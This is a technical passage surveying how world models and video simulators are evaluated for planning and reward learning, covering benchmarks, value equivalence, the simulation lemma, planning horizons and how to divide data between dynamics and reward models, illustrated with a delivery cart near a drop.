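Several recent benchmarks score video simulators on how well they perform a task. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an agent propose several plans, generate a video of each, carry out the most promising one, and plan again from what it saw. In one task, the agent moved through scanned buildings to identify objects that were partly hidden or seen from awkward angles. Without a simulator, it succeeded in 50.3 per cent of 551 episodes. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, raised this to 58.3 per cent as released and to 62.6 per cent after further training on images paired with actions. All six generators given this training improved. After it, SVD, with only 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0 per cent, slightly above the best untuned open model. Each rate has a standard error of about two points, so the consistent improvement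 is better evidence than any one comparison.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. Their visual-quality score, which averages two networks' ratings of how attractive and how clear the images are, did not reliably correlate with success. Their controllability score did, but it is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted view and the true view after the same action, so a perceptual metric was informative when they used it to compare each prediction with the real result of its action. Good control is also possible without retraining, since the most successful simulator in this task, at 64.8 per cent, was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator steered only by text.

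The gains nearly vanished when the agent had to move objects with a robot arm, apparently because physical contact is harder to predict than a new view of a room. The agent succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time without a simulator, between 44.0 and 44.5 per cent with untuned simulators, and 46.5 per cent with the best retrained one.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on robot manipulation and averaged 16 video measures into one score. This score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data, and 0.360 with success when the model itself planned the actions. But the last two correlations come from only six models and two tasks. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level, so there are too few models to tell how weak the link is. The score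 also includes measures of physics and control, so it does not measure appearance alone.

Two of the models were also used to test five robot policies. Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored almost equally on how closely their videos' features matched real ones (0.92 and 0.93), but Ctrl-World's estimates of the policies' success closely followed those of a conventional physics simulator, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's followed them less well. Both models overestimated success, which is a worse error than underestimating it when the aim is to learn about hazards. Shang and colleagues attribute the overestimates partly to overfitting to successful recordings, and some of the error may also come from the vision-language model that judged success in the generated clips.

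*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) gives video generators a starting image and a task, converts the resulting videos into robot actions, and runs those actions in a physics simulator. All the generators averaged between 77 and 79 out of 100 on a standard video-quality score, but their success on individual tasks ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The clearest comparison is between Cosmos-Predict 2.5 before and after further training on 50 recordings per task. Its quality score on the robot tasks moved only from 77.0 to 77.1, and the score's image-clarity component fell from 74.5 to 64.9, but its success rate rose from 10 to 50 per cent at picking up an object and from 0 to 40 per cent at pulling one.

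Each of those rates is based on ten attempts, though success rose on all eight tasks. The benchmark also tests whether a generated plan can be carried out. A generator could do well at that and badly at predicting the result of an action someone else has chosen, or the reverse.

Choosing plans by the quality of their predicted images does not seem to help either. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot that took the first candidate plan succeeded in 65.9 per cent of 1,200 episodes. When it chose between candidates by the SSIM, aesthetic quality or sharpness of their predicted images, it succeeded in 65.5 to 66.1 per cent. But choosing by a learned estimate of each plan's value gave only 66.8 per cent, also within the margin of error, so the candidates may have been too similar for any choice to matter.

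Image scores do sometimes pick the best model. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that predicted images from a touch sensor while a robot inserted a plug. The model with the highest SSIM, 0.746, succeeded every time. The next, at 0.456, never did, and the lowest, at 0.278, succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. SSIM would have picked the best model here but put the other two in the wrong order. In a study of collisions, discussed later with model exploitation, squared error did not predict planning quality.

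### From looks to decisions

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges these kinds of test on an eight-level ladder. The last column applies the ladder to the delivery cart.

| Level | What it tests | Typical measures | For the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | FID, FVD, aesthetic ratings | Do the clips look like footage of a cart? |
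| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Do they match the recorded trips? |
| L2 | Agreement with the instruction | Ratings by vision-language models | Does the cart make the delivery it was asked to make? |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Physics questions, depth, contact | Does an unsupported cart fall? |
| L4 | Response to actions | Results of different actions from one starting point | Does steering towards the drop bring the cart closer by the right amount? |
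| L5 | Rewards and outcomes | Accuracy and calibration of predicted success | Does it fall in about 5 edge trips in 100? |
| L6 | Evaluation of policies | Agreement with real rankings | Does the inner route come out ahead? |
| L7 | Better decisions | Real improvement after planning or training | Does the cart do better in reality? |

Yu and colleagues regard L4 as the first level that clearly separates a simulator for decisions from a video predictor. A model can pass L1 by learning what usually happened next in the recordings, without learning what would have happened after a different action. If careful operators always slowed down near the drop, for example, the recordings would show little about steering there at full speed.

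They caution that the levels do not lie on one scale. Moving up the levels changes several things at once: from judging the video to judging decisions, from recorded actions to chosen ones, from fixed action sequences to a policy that reacts, and from policies given in advance to policies optimised inside the model. A model may therefore fail a low level and pass a high one. MuZero's model, which produces no images, has no meaningful score at L0.

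L7 is the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it is hard to interpret alone because the result also depends on the reward model and the optimiser. In a survey of about forty papers on using world models for decisions, Yu and colleagues found that L1 and L7 were reported most often, and many papers reported only those two. If a system evaluated on those two levels alone fails, readers can't tell whether the simulator got the consequences of actions wrong. Yu and colleagues advise reporting the levels separately, so that a good score for appearance cannot make up for a failure to respond to actions.

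### Legibility and realism

Yu and colleagues list six uses for a world model, from prediction to policy optimisation. They don't include generating clips for people to label, but they do say that L0 matters when people inspect rollouts. L0 matters a great deal in reward learning because raters have only the picture to judge by, and both ReQueST and DROPJ produced some clips that people could not interpret.

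Appearance also affects any reward model that takes images as input. In Rahtz and colleagues' system, the reward model learned from generated images and scored generated images during planning, so a constant tint would probably have done less harm than the flickering apples did. If the same reward model had to score images from a real camera, the tint could matter, as the recoloured track did for DROPJ.

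Visual scores are also an easy way to catch gross failures. If PSNR collapses after step 60 of every rollout, step 100 should not be labelled. *DexWM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, keeps PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as auxiliary measures and separately counts videos in which an object vanishes without being hidden, an object breaks apart, or the scene changes abruptly. Besides the usual scores, *GroundedDream* (2026) tracks the target object in the real and generated videos and measures the distance between the two positions. For the cart, a similar measurement of the wheel's distance from the edge would detect the error that is masked by 6,892 other pixels in the visual scores.

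Raters need legible clips, which show clearly whatever the label depends on. A legible clip doesn't have to look like camera footage. A plain diagram with the cart as a rectangle and the drop as a red line would have a terrible FVD, but anyone could see whether a wheel had crossed the line. If a photorealistic clip left the edge in deep shadow, a rater couldn't tell. Developers can improve legibility by devoting the simulator's capacity to wheels and edges and leaving the floor's texture blurred.

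Realism may make a false clip more persuasive. In one *RoboWM-Bench* video, an object rises when fingers touch it without gripping it, and a rater could easily miss that the grip is missing. Shang and colleagues' 70 annotators gave their highest marks for obeying physics to two commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. These two and one other model made the sharpest-looking robot videos, but the arm movements in Veo's and Wan's videos matched the recorded ones poorly, scoring about 0.12 on a scale where Ctrl-World scored 0.48. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the commercial generators received only text and could have shown a different but valid movement. Still, the annotators had no recording of what the same actions would really have done, and people who label clips for a reward model don't have one either.

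## Accuracy defined by decisions, when the reward is not yet known

A planner uses a simulator to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If two simulators always lead it to the same behaviour, it can use either, however different the images they produce. Value equivalence defines accuracy this way, so a model of limited size can ignore anything that doesn't affect the agent's choices. But this definition requires a known reward, and in reward learning people have not supplied the reward yet.

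### Bellman updates and value equivalence

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Let v(s) be a guess at the value of each state s. A Bellman update improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, S′ is the next state, and E averages over both. Repeating the update leads to the policy's true values from any first guess. For the cart, let v be 10 for a completed edge delivery and −100 for a fall. The update for setting out along the edge then gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, as in the first section.

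The next state enters this formula only through its average value, so a simulator can get the next state wrong and still produce the right update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T is the update under one model and T̃ the update under the other.

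Suppose a simulator blurs the floor, the walls and every detail of the cart, and keeps only the outcome of each trip, including a 5 per cent chance of a fall on the edge route. The edge route has a value of 4.5 and the inner route a value of 6, the same as in the real environment. The simulator is therefore value equivalent to the real environment for this reward, although its PSNR would be very low.

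Choosing the right route requires even less accuracy, because the modelled fall rate only has to be above the break-even rate of 4/110, or about 0.036. In a simulator with a fall rate of 0.04, the edge is worth 5.6, so the simulator isn't value equivalent, but the cart still takes the inner route, as it would with a rate of 0.5. At 0.03 the cart takes the edge, even though 0.03 is much closer to the true rate than 0.5 is. Value equivalence is therefore stricter than this one decision requires, which is worthwhile if the same simulator has to support other decisions too.

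### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Suppose an edge trip can end in a delivery, a fall, or a delivery with a damaged parcel. The three probabilities add up to 1, so only two can vary independently. If a model has to match the true average of one value function, a line of acceptable models remains. If it also has to match the average of a second, independent function, only the true probabilities remain.

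Grimm and colleagues prove the general version. Adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of value-equivalent models, and a model that is equivalent for all policies and all functions must be the true one. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, and the rewards known, the set has at most

S(SA − mk)

dimensions. This reaches zero when the policies between them cover every action and there are as many independent functions as states. They also show that a model that gives the right update for two functions gives the right update for every weighted sum of them, which turns out to be useful when the reward is uncertain.

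The looser standard helps most when a model is too small to get everything right. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood ones, which are trained to predict every recorded transition and so are subject to objective mismatch. Both kinds learned from the same random behaviour in small tasks, including a maze of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object. The researchers also varied how complex the models could be. When the functions to match were the true values of randomly generated policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, most clearly when model complexity was most limited. Value-equivalent models also did better in cart-pole, where both the models and the value functions were neural networks. The rewards were available throughout, so these experiments don't test what happens when someone changes the reward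 afterwards.

Requiring equivalence for all functions is wasteful, because most functions are not the values of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that the model give each policy its true value:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value of policy π in the model. If this holds for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. Leaving out a single policy can break the guarantee, because it may be the only optimal one. The guarantee also covers only exact equality, and the paper leaves approximate models to future work.

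Many different models can be proper value equivalent. If part of the state never affects any policy's value, that part can behave in any way in the model. In a version of the four-room maze, one such model included diagonal moves that the real maze does not allow, but its errors cancelled out, so every policy kept its correct value.

### Value-aware training and the disappearing fall

This way of training models is older than the term "value equivalence". Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning (VAML) in 2017. VAML trains the model to reduce the worst error in predicted value across a family of possible value functions. A later version, IterVAML, replaces the family with the agent's current value estimate.

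MuZero does something similar with a latent model. Starting from a recorded state, it runs the model forward K steps under the recorded actions and minimises

Σ [(V_k − v(z_k))² + (r_k − r̃(z_k))²]

over the steps k = 0 to K. Here z_k is the predicted latent state, V_k is a value target computed from real rewards and later value estimates, r_k is the real reward, and r̃ is the predicted one. Grimm and colleagues show in the 2021 paper that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising it also limits the model's proper-value-equivalence error for the policy that collected the data. That is one policy, while the planning guarantee needs all the deterministic ones. Adding a loss for stored past policies gave MuZero a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

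These losses have a flaw that matters for rare hazards. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the losses can favour a wrong model when the model is stochastic, because training compares the value of one sampled outcome from the model with the value of one real outcome. As with squared pixel error, a simulator that generates falls at the correct rate scores worse than one that never generates them. A mismatch between a fall and a delivery gives a loss of 110², or 12,100, so the average loss is about 1,150 for the correct model and 605 for the model without falls.

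Voelcker and colleagues trace the bias to the sampled loss adding the variance of the model's generated values to the true error. They correct it by drawing several outcomes from the model to estimate this variance, then subtracting it from the loss. With this correction, the cart's loss is lowest at the correct rate of 0.05. In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate value predictions except where the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting a MuZero-style loss also clearly improved the control of simulated humanoids, though it made less difference for simulated dogs. Even when corrected, a MuZero-style loss can produce wrong values for individual states, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning those values with an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

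A deterministic model avoids the variance problem, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives the right expected values even in a random environment. This is less reassuring for reward learning, because those values can become wrong when the reward changes. For example, a simulator could end every edge trip in a late delivery worth exactly 4.5, which would give both routes their correct values without ever showing a fall. If people later decided that the penalty for a fall should be 50, the edge route's true value would be 7, but the simulator would still show late deliveries worth 4.5.

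Checks on predicted reward can also miss faults that ruin planning. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, tested five sizes of TD-MPC2, a planner trained with a MuZero-style loss, on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. All five had reward prediction errors between 0.028 and 0.091, but the largest model earned a return of only 0.9, while the others earned 13 to 92. The problem was visible in the largest model's predicted latent states, which had an error of 2.62 against the real ones, compared with 0.91 for the next worst model.

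Vakalis recommends reporting both kinds of check, which seems right, but the case against value-based checks is weaker than the headline result suggests. The largest model also had the highest Bellman error, 6.73 compared with at most 2.78 for the others, and rescaling the value-based errors recovered the correct ordering. The same model planned competently on four related tasks.

### An unknown penalty and an unknown concern

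If the simulator has the right fall rate, not knowing how bad a fall is does little harm. The break-even fall rate is 4/(10 + L), where L is the penalty for a fall, so it changes as people's judgement of the fall changes.

| Penalty for a fall | Break-even fall rate | Better route at 5 falls in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.067 | Edge |
| 100 | 0.036 | Inner |
| 400 | 0.010 | Inner |

A simulator with the correct rate of 0.05 leads to the right route at any penalty. One with a rate of 0.04 leads to the wrong route only if the penalty is between 70 and 90, and the loss is at most 1 per trip. With a rate of 0.01, the route is wrong for any penalty between 70 and 390, and the loss can reach 16 per trip. How much a given error in the rate matters therefore depends on the penalty.

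Preparing for a concern that nobody has mentioned is much harder. Suppose the true fall rate is 1 in 100, and a developer builds a compact simulator that treats all falls as one outcome and is value equivalent when every fall carries a penalty of 100. Half of the falls actually drop the cargo on bare ground and half drop it on a footpath, and people who saw this would set the penalty for a fall onto the footpath at 1,000. The edge route is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.4, so the cart should take the inner route. In the simulator, the edge route is still worth 8.9.

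The simulator leaves out the landing place because the reward ignores it, and the reward goes on ignoring it because raters never see it.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) demonstrates the first half of this problem in a small gridworld, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent's success depended far more on which variables a simulator got wrong than on the simulator's total error. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with one simulator and 37 per cent with another, although their total errors differed by 1 per cent. The world also contained two details irrelevant to the task, a fixed colour and a signal that switched at every step. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with each of two other simulators, one that got the colour wrong and one that got the signal wrong.

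They then kept both simulators the same but changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was active, and the inactive goal became a hazard. Success with the simulator that got the colour wrong fell to 82 per cent, and in one illustrated run the agent walked into the hazard. Success with the other simulator stayed at 97 per cent, although its total error was slightly larger.

Compression can discard a detail before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained latent models in an artificial environment where four hidden quantities determined everything relevant to the task. A simple readout of the latent state recovered these quantities with an R² of only 0.10 (1 is perfect) when the training target was a single value, and 0.765 when all four were targets. The number of independent pieces of the task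 state that the models preserved matched the number of independent training targets, from one to four.

Learning to reconstruct images can preserve things visible in every frame, even without such targets. But a conspicuous distractor dominated the reconstruction in Vakalis's main experiment, and a property like friction isn't visible in a single frame.

### Preparing for more than one reward

Developers could require value equivalence for every reward they still consider plausible, much as the original VAML guards against the worst of several value functions. How hard this requirement is to meet depends on what they are unsure about. If they are unsure only about how to weigh deliveries against falls, a simulator that gets both probabilities right meets it, because every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the same two outcomes.

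The accuracy requirement grows quickly when the outcomes people care about are unknown. If a reward is 1 when cargo lands on a particular patch of ground and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of landing there. A simulator that gives the correct expected value for every such patch must get the whole distribution of landing places right, so value equivalence allows no simplification.

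Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study how many goals are needed for an agent's values to determine the dynamics completely. In a finite deterministic world, one goal is usually enough. If outcomes are random, it is enough to have as many suitably independent goals as states. They recovered the dynamics of a four-room maze almost perfectly from 1 goal when it was deterministic, 4 when it was windy and 20 when it included random teleports. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports that the dynamics recovered from an agent become more accurate as the agent learns to handle longer-horizon goals. A simulator that has to work for even a modest variety of rewards may therefore have little room for harmless errors.

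Its training data would have to be just as broad. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculate how much data this takes in worlds small enough to list every state. Their agent first explores without a reward. Someone then chooses a reward function, and the agent must use only the data it already has to find a policy within ε of the best one. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the algorithm needs on the order of S²A/ε² runs, multiplied by a power of H. The same data work for any number of reward functions, even ones an adversary picks. Knowing the reward in advance would reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of about S.

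The algorithm can safely ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and such rare states can't change the expected total much. With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is 1 in 2 million. Catastrophes widen the range of rewards that must be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Without falls, the cart's rewards could run from 0 to 10, but a fall at −100 widens that range from 10 to 110. Keeping the same accuracy in the original units then requires an ε 11 times smaller after rescaling, and about 121 times as many runs.

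A more basic problem is that the exploration happens in the real environment. The algorithm first learns policies that try to reach each state, including the one where the cart is at the bottom of the drop. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) aims to reduce the error in the value of any policy under any reward, which is what a simulator for reward learning needs, but it too requires data from wherever a policy might go. Rahtz and colleagues sensibly told people to explore without falling, but this gives up that kind of guarantee at the hazard.

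### Listing hazards and retraining

Developers often know some of the things people will care about before they know how much each one matters. They can list events that the simulator must predict correctly whatever the reward is, such as a fall, a collision with a person, or cargo on the footpath. Each item is a predicate, meaning a statement that is true or false of a state. If the simulator correctly predicts the discounted number of steps for which each predicate will hold under every policy, it gives the right value for any reward that is a weighted sum of the predicates. Labels are then needed only to learn the weights. Combinations may need their own entries, because a collision while carrying acid can be worse than the collision and the acid counted separately.

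Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, build a model on a similar principle. The model predicts reward only from a set of symbolic components within its latent state, so it can adapt to new rewards defined over the same symbols without more experience. It does not have this advantage when the new reward depends on something that no symbol represents.

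The list of relevant variables may not need much detail. In one of Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, an error measure that only marked which variables mattered predicted planning success as well as one that used exactly how much each mattered. The rank correlation between error and success was −0.99 for both. But their attempt to estimate the weights from data failed, so someone still had to know which variables were relevant.

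A learned model without the irrelevant variables succeeded in only 4 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for a model trained on all the variables equally, because the smaller model's rollouts drifted away from the situations it had trained on. A list of predicates is therefore better used as a minimum standard for a general simulator than as a complete list of what to simulate.

A model can also have a small average error over the listed variables and still fail to predict a step the task depends on. Another of Wang and colleagues' models learned from random behaviour, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that the agent would be carrying the key after a pickup. The goal was therefore unreachable in the model, and the agent never succeeded. For the cart, this means checking the fall rate on edge trips specifically.

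Retraining the simulator whenever the reward model changes would avoid having to anticipate everything. IterVAML and MuZero already update their models as their value estimates improve. However, *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) added a loss for predicting the next latent state because value estimates early in training were too inaccurate to train the model by themselves. A reward model fitted to the first few dozen labels would probably be no more reliable. A new reward also leads to new policies, and Wang and colleagues cite an analysis by He and colleagues (2024) in which MuZero's learned model generalised poorly to policies it had not seen.

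Retraining also can't recover where the cargo lands unless some label depends on it. Raters might notice the footpath if they saw real footage alongside the generated clips, but recordings of careful operation contain few or no falls. It is probably safer to keep the simulator broad while people are still labelling and to train a smaller value-equivalent model for planning once the reward has settled, though none of these projects tried that.

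### What a human judge would see

A purely value-equivalent latent model may not produce anything a rater can view. MuZero's loss doesn't require its latent states to retain the appearance of the scene. Developers could train a decoder afterwards, but it could recover only what the latent state had kept and would have to fill in the rest with what was typical in its training images. If the latent state didn't record where the cargo landed, the decoder might draw the cargo on bare ground every time.

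Even a perfect decoder would reproduce the model's mistakes. Raters would see the cart arrive late on every edge trip, or an agent move diagonally through a maze where that is impossible. These errors don't make the plans worse as long as the reward stays the same, but a rater could form a preference about an event that never happens, or miss one that does.

Yu and colleagues argue that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, which they call a decision contract. They treat value equivalence as only an informal analogy when a latent model has no decoder and nobody has specified a set of rewards. In reward learning, the declared outcomes would have to include whatever raters need to see to decide what they value.

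## How much simulator error a planning horizon can bear

Value equivalence guarantees good plans only if the simulator's values are exactly right, and the values from a learned simulator never are. For simulators that are slightly wrong, an older result called the simulation lemma limits the error in the whole return, given a limit on the error in each predicted step. Each step has to be more accurate over a longer horizon to keep the error in the return within the same limit.

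### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma for worlds small enough to list every state. Suppose every transition probability and every expected reward in the simulator is within α of the true one. Then every policy's return in the simulator is within ε of its real return, provided α is no larger than about

(ε / (N T G))²

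Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible, and G is the largest return possible within T steps. Kearns and Singh wanted to prove that an agent can learn to act well in a manageable number of steps. A very strict α was enough for that proof, but it is far too strict to be a practical specification for a simulator. With 100 states, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, α is about 4 in 10 billion, ignoring a constant factor.

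Later versions are much less demanding. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual one, for rewards between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest error in any expected reward, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state. Total variation distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the real cart falls on 5 edge trips in 100 and the simulated cart on 1 in 100, the distance is 0.04. For every policy,

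|V − Ṽ| ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where V is the real value and Ṽ the simulated one. A wrong reward costs at most e per step, and about 1/(1 − γ) steps count, so the bound multiplies reward error by the effective horizon. It multiplies dynamics error by roughly the square of the horizon. One wrong transition can put the simulated agent in a state where every later reward is wrong too, and this can happen at any step.

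Lobel and Parr show that this bound is far too pessimistic over long horizons. The usual proof adds a fresh error of δ at every step, which eventually comes to more than 100 per cent of the probability. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This gives

|V − Ṽ| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

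The table compares the two bounds for a simulator with perfect rewards and δ = 0.01.

| γ | Largest possible return | Usual bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Nobody can improve on the figures in the last column without knowing more about the simulator than e and δ. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example, which can be applied to a cart patrolling the ledge. The cart earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. If the real chance of a fall is 0.01 per step and the simulator never generates one, then at γ = 0.99 the simulator predicts a return of 100, but the real return is about 50. An error of one percentage point per step makes the predicted return about twice the real one because only 37 per cent of real carts are still on the ledge after 100 steps.

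These figures apply to a policy chosen in advance. If the developer picks the policy that scores best in the simulator, the possible loss doubles, because the simulator's score may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full amount.

The lemma also has an exact form, which Jamieson gives in a University of Washington course on the statistics of reinforcement learning:

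Q − Q̃ = γ(I − γP̃)⁻¹(P − P̃)V

Q is the value of taking a given action and then following the policy, and P and P̃ are the matrices of real and simulated transition probabilities. The product (P − P̃)V is the error in the expected value of the next state, and the inverse matrix sums these errors, with discounting, wherever the policy goes in the simulator. Confusing two states of equal value therefore adds no error, which is the idea behind value equivalence. But V depends on the reward, so a developer who doesn't know the reward yet has to use δ, which treats every confusion as if it could cause the largest possible error.

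### Planning less far ahead

If error grows with the horizon, an agent might do better by planning less far ahead than its true objective requires. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) distinguishes the discount factor that defines success, with horizon H₀, from the one the planner uses, with horizon H. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on the loss has two parts. The first is H₀ − H, the loss from planning less far ahead. The second comes from model error and grows with H² but shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling the planning horizon without increasing this part takes about 16 times as much data.

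Jiang and colleagues explain the second part as overfitting. If only immediate reward counts, the rewards usually determine the best policy regardless of the dynamics. As the discount factor approaches 1, almost any policy could be best under some dynamics, so random errors in the data can make a bad policy look best.

They tested this on 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, judging policies by a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With between 5 and 50 short recordings, the best discount factor for planning was on average far below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. To choose it in practice, they planned on one part of the recordings with different discount factors, scored each resulting policy in a model built from the rest, and kept the discount factor that scored best. This came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

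Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider the bound loose because it ignores the structure of the task. Under their bound, a short horizon does little harm if actions barely affect what happens next or if all states have similar values. They also argue that short horizons may help more when the agent cannot observe the full state, such as when it relies on a camera.

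The cart's ledge is a poor candidate on both counts, because steering decides whether the cart falls and a fall changes the return by 110. A short horizon can also hide the hazard. With γ = 0.5, a penalty of 100 that arrives in ten steps counts as 0.1. If the horizon is chosen using held-out recordings that contain no falls, this problem would go unnoticed because a short-sighted policy would look safe. A shorter horizon therefore suits hazards that soon follow the actions that cause them, or hazards whose lead-up raters have already marked as unsafe.

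### Separate allowances for dynamics and reward

In reward learning the reward model is wrong as well, and improving it costs a different kind of effort from improving the simulator. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound with a separate coefficient for each error. It applies to continuous states such as positions, but it assumes deterministic dynamics. Write ε_rew for the largest error in the reward model and ε_dyn for the largest distance between the predicted and real next state. Then

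|J − J̃| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

J and J̃ are the policy's real and predicted returns. L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy, respectively. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.8, L_π = 0.25 and L_r = 1, the coefficient of the reward error is 1/0.1 = 10, and that of the dynamics error is 0.9 × 1.25 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 112.5. Here L_f(1 + L_π) is 1, so a gap between the simulated and real positions neither grows nor shrinks by itself, but each step can add another ε_dyn to it. To keep the predicted return within 1 of the real return, with this allowance split equally between the two errors, a developer needs a reward error below 0.05 and a dynamics error below 0.0044.

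The dynamics coefficient is very sensitive to L_π, which measures how sharply the policy reacts. Raising L_π from 0.25 to 0.35 increases the coefficient from 112.5 to about 434. At 0.4, the product γL_f(1 + L_π) exceeds 1 and the bound no longer applies, a case that Timor and colleagues leave open.

Hazards tend to make the constants very large. Suppose the cart's position is in metres and the reward drops by 110 over the last centimetre before the edge. L_r is then 11,000 and the dynamics coefficient is about 1.2 million, so keeping the return error below 1 would require predicting the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors produced the same kind of sudden drop by giving the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. This made their labels clear, but it makes a bound based on the steepest change in reward useless.

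Timor and colleagues compared the bound with the actual error in return in 525 test cases with known constants. The bound held in all of them but was usually loose. The median bound was about 29 times the actual error on standard linear control problems and about 286 times on an artificial benchmark. In the worst cases, however, the actual error reached 99.9 per cent of the bound, so developers can't just divide the bound by 29 to estimate the error.

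### Dividing a budget between recordings and labels

Because the two errors have separate coefficients, Timor and colleagues can calculate how to divide a budget between transitions for the simulator and labels for the reward model. They assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, with exponent a for dynamics and b for reward. At the best division, the last pound spent on either kind of data reduces the bound by the same amount. Their rule then comes down to

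(money for dynamics) / (money for reward) = (a × D) / (b × R)

where D and R are what the dynamics error and the reward error each still contribute to the bound.

In an artificial environment built from random neural networks, the measured exponents were a = 0.11 for the simulator and b = 0.96 for the reward model. Ten times as much data reduced the reward model's squared error by 89 per cent but the simulator's by only 22 per cent. With these exponents, a developer should spend about equally on the two even when the simulator's error contributes nine times as much to the bound, because extra spending reduces that error so slowly. The gap between the exponents may not be typical, since both were close to 1 in the linear control problems that Timor and colleagues used to test the rule.

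The rule works badly with worst-case Lipschitz constants. In those control problems, it recommended a ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples that was about 2,000 times too high. When Timor and colleagues replaced the constants with measurements of how much small changes in each model affected the policy's value, the median error in nonlinear test cases was about 6 per cent. That requires evaluating the policy in many slightly altered models, which they concede may be impractical at scale. A rougher version is probably more useful for a real project, with a pilot study that doubles each kind of data in turn to see which improves the agent more.

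### Noisy labels and biased labels

The quality of the labels matters too, and here Timor and colleagues distinguish random noise from systematic error. They analyse REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Suppose every reward carries independent random noise with an average of zero. The direction in which REINFORCE changes the policy is still right on average, and the noise adds at most

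σ²HW² / [K(1 − γ)²]

to the variance. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H the number of steps per run, K the number of runs, and W² measures how strongly the policy responds to its parameters. Four times as many runs halve the effect of the noise in standard-deviation terms.

Careful labels on fewer runs are a better buy than cheap labels on more runs if doubling the money spent on labelling each run cuts the noise variance by more than half. If it cuts the variance by less, cheap labels are better.

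If errors in the rewards depend on what the agent does, REINFORCE keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction however many runs it uses, because bias doesn't average out. For example, if raters sometimes mistakenly score an edge trip too high or too low, enough labels will correct for those mistakes, but not for clips that never show a fall.

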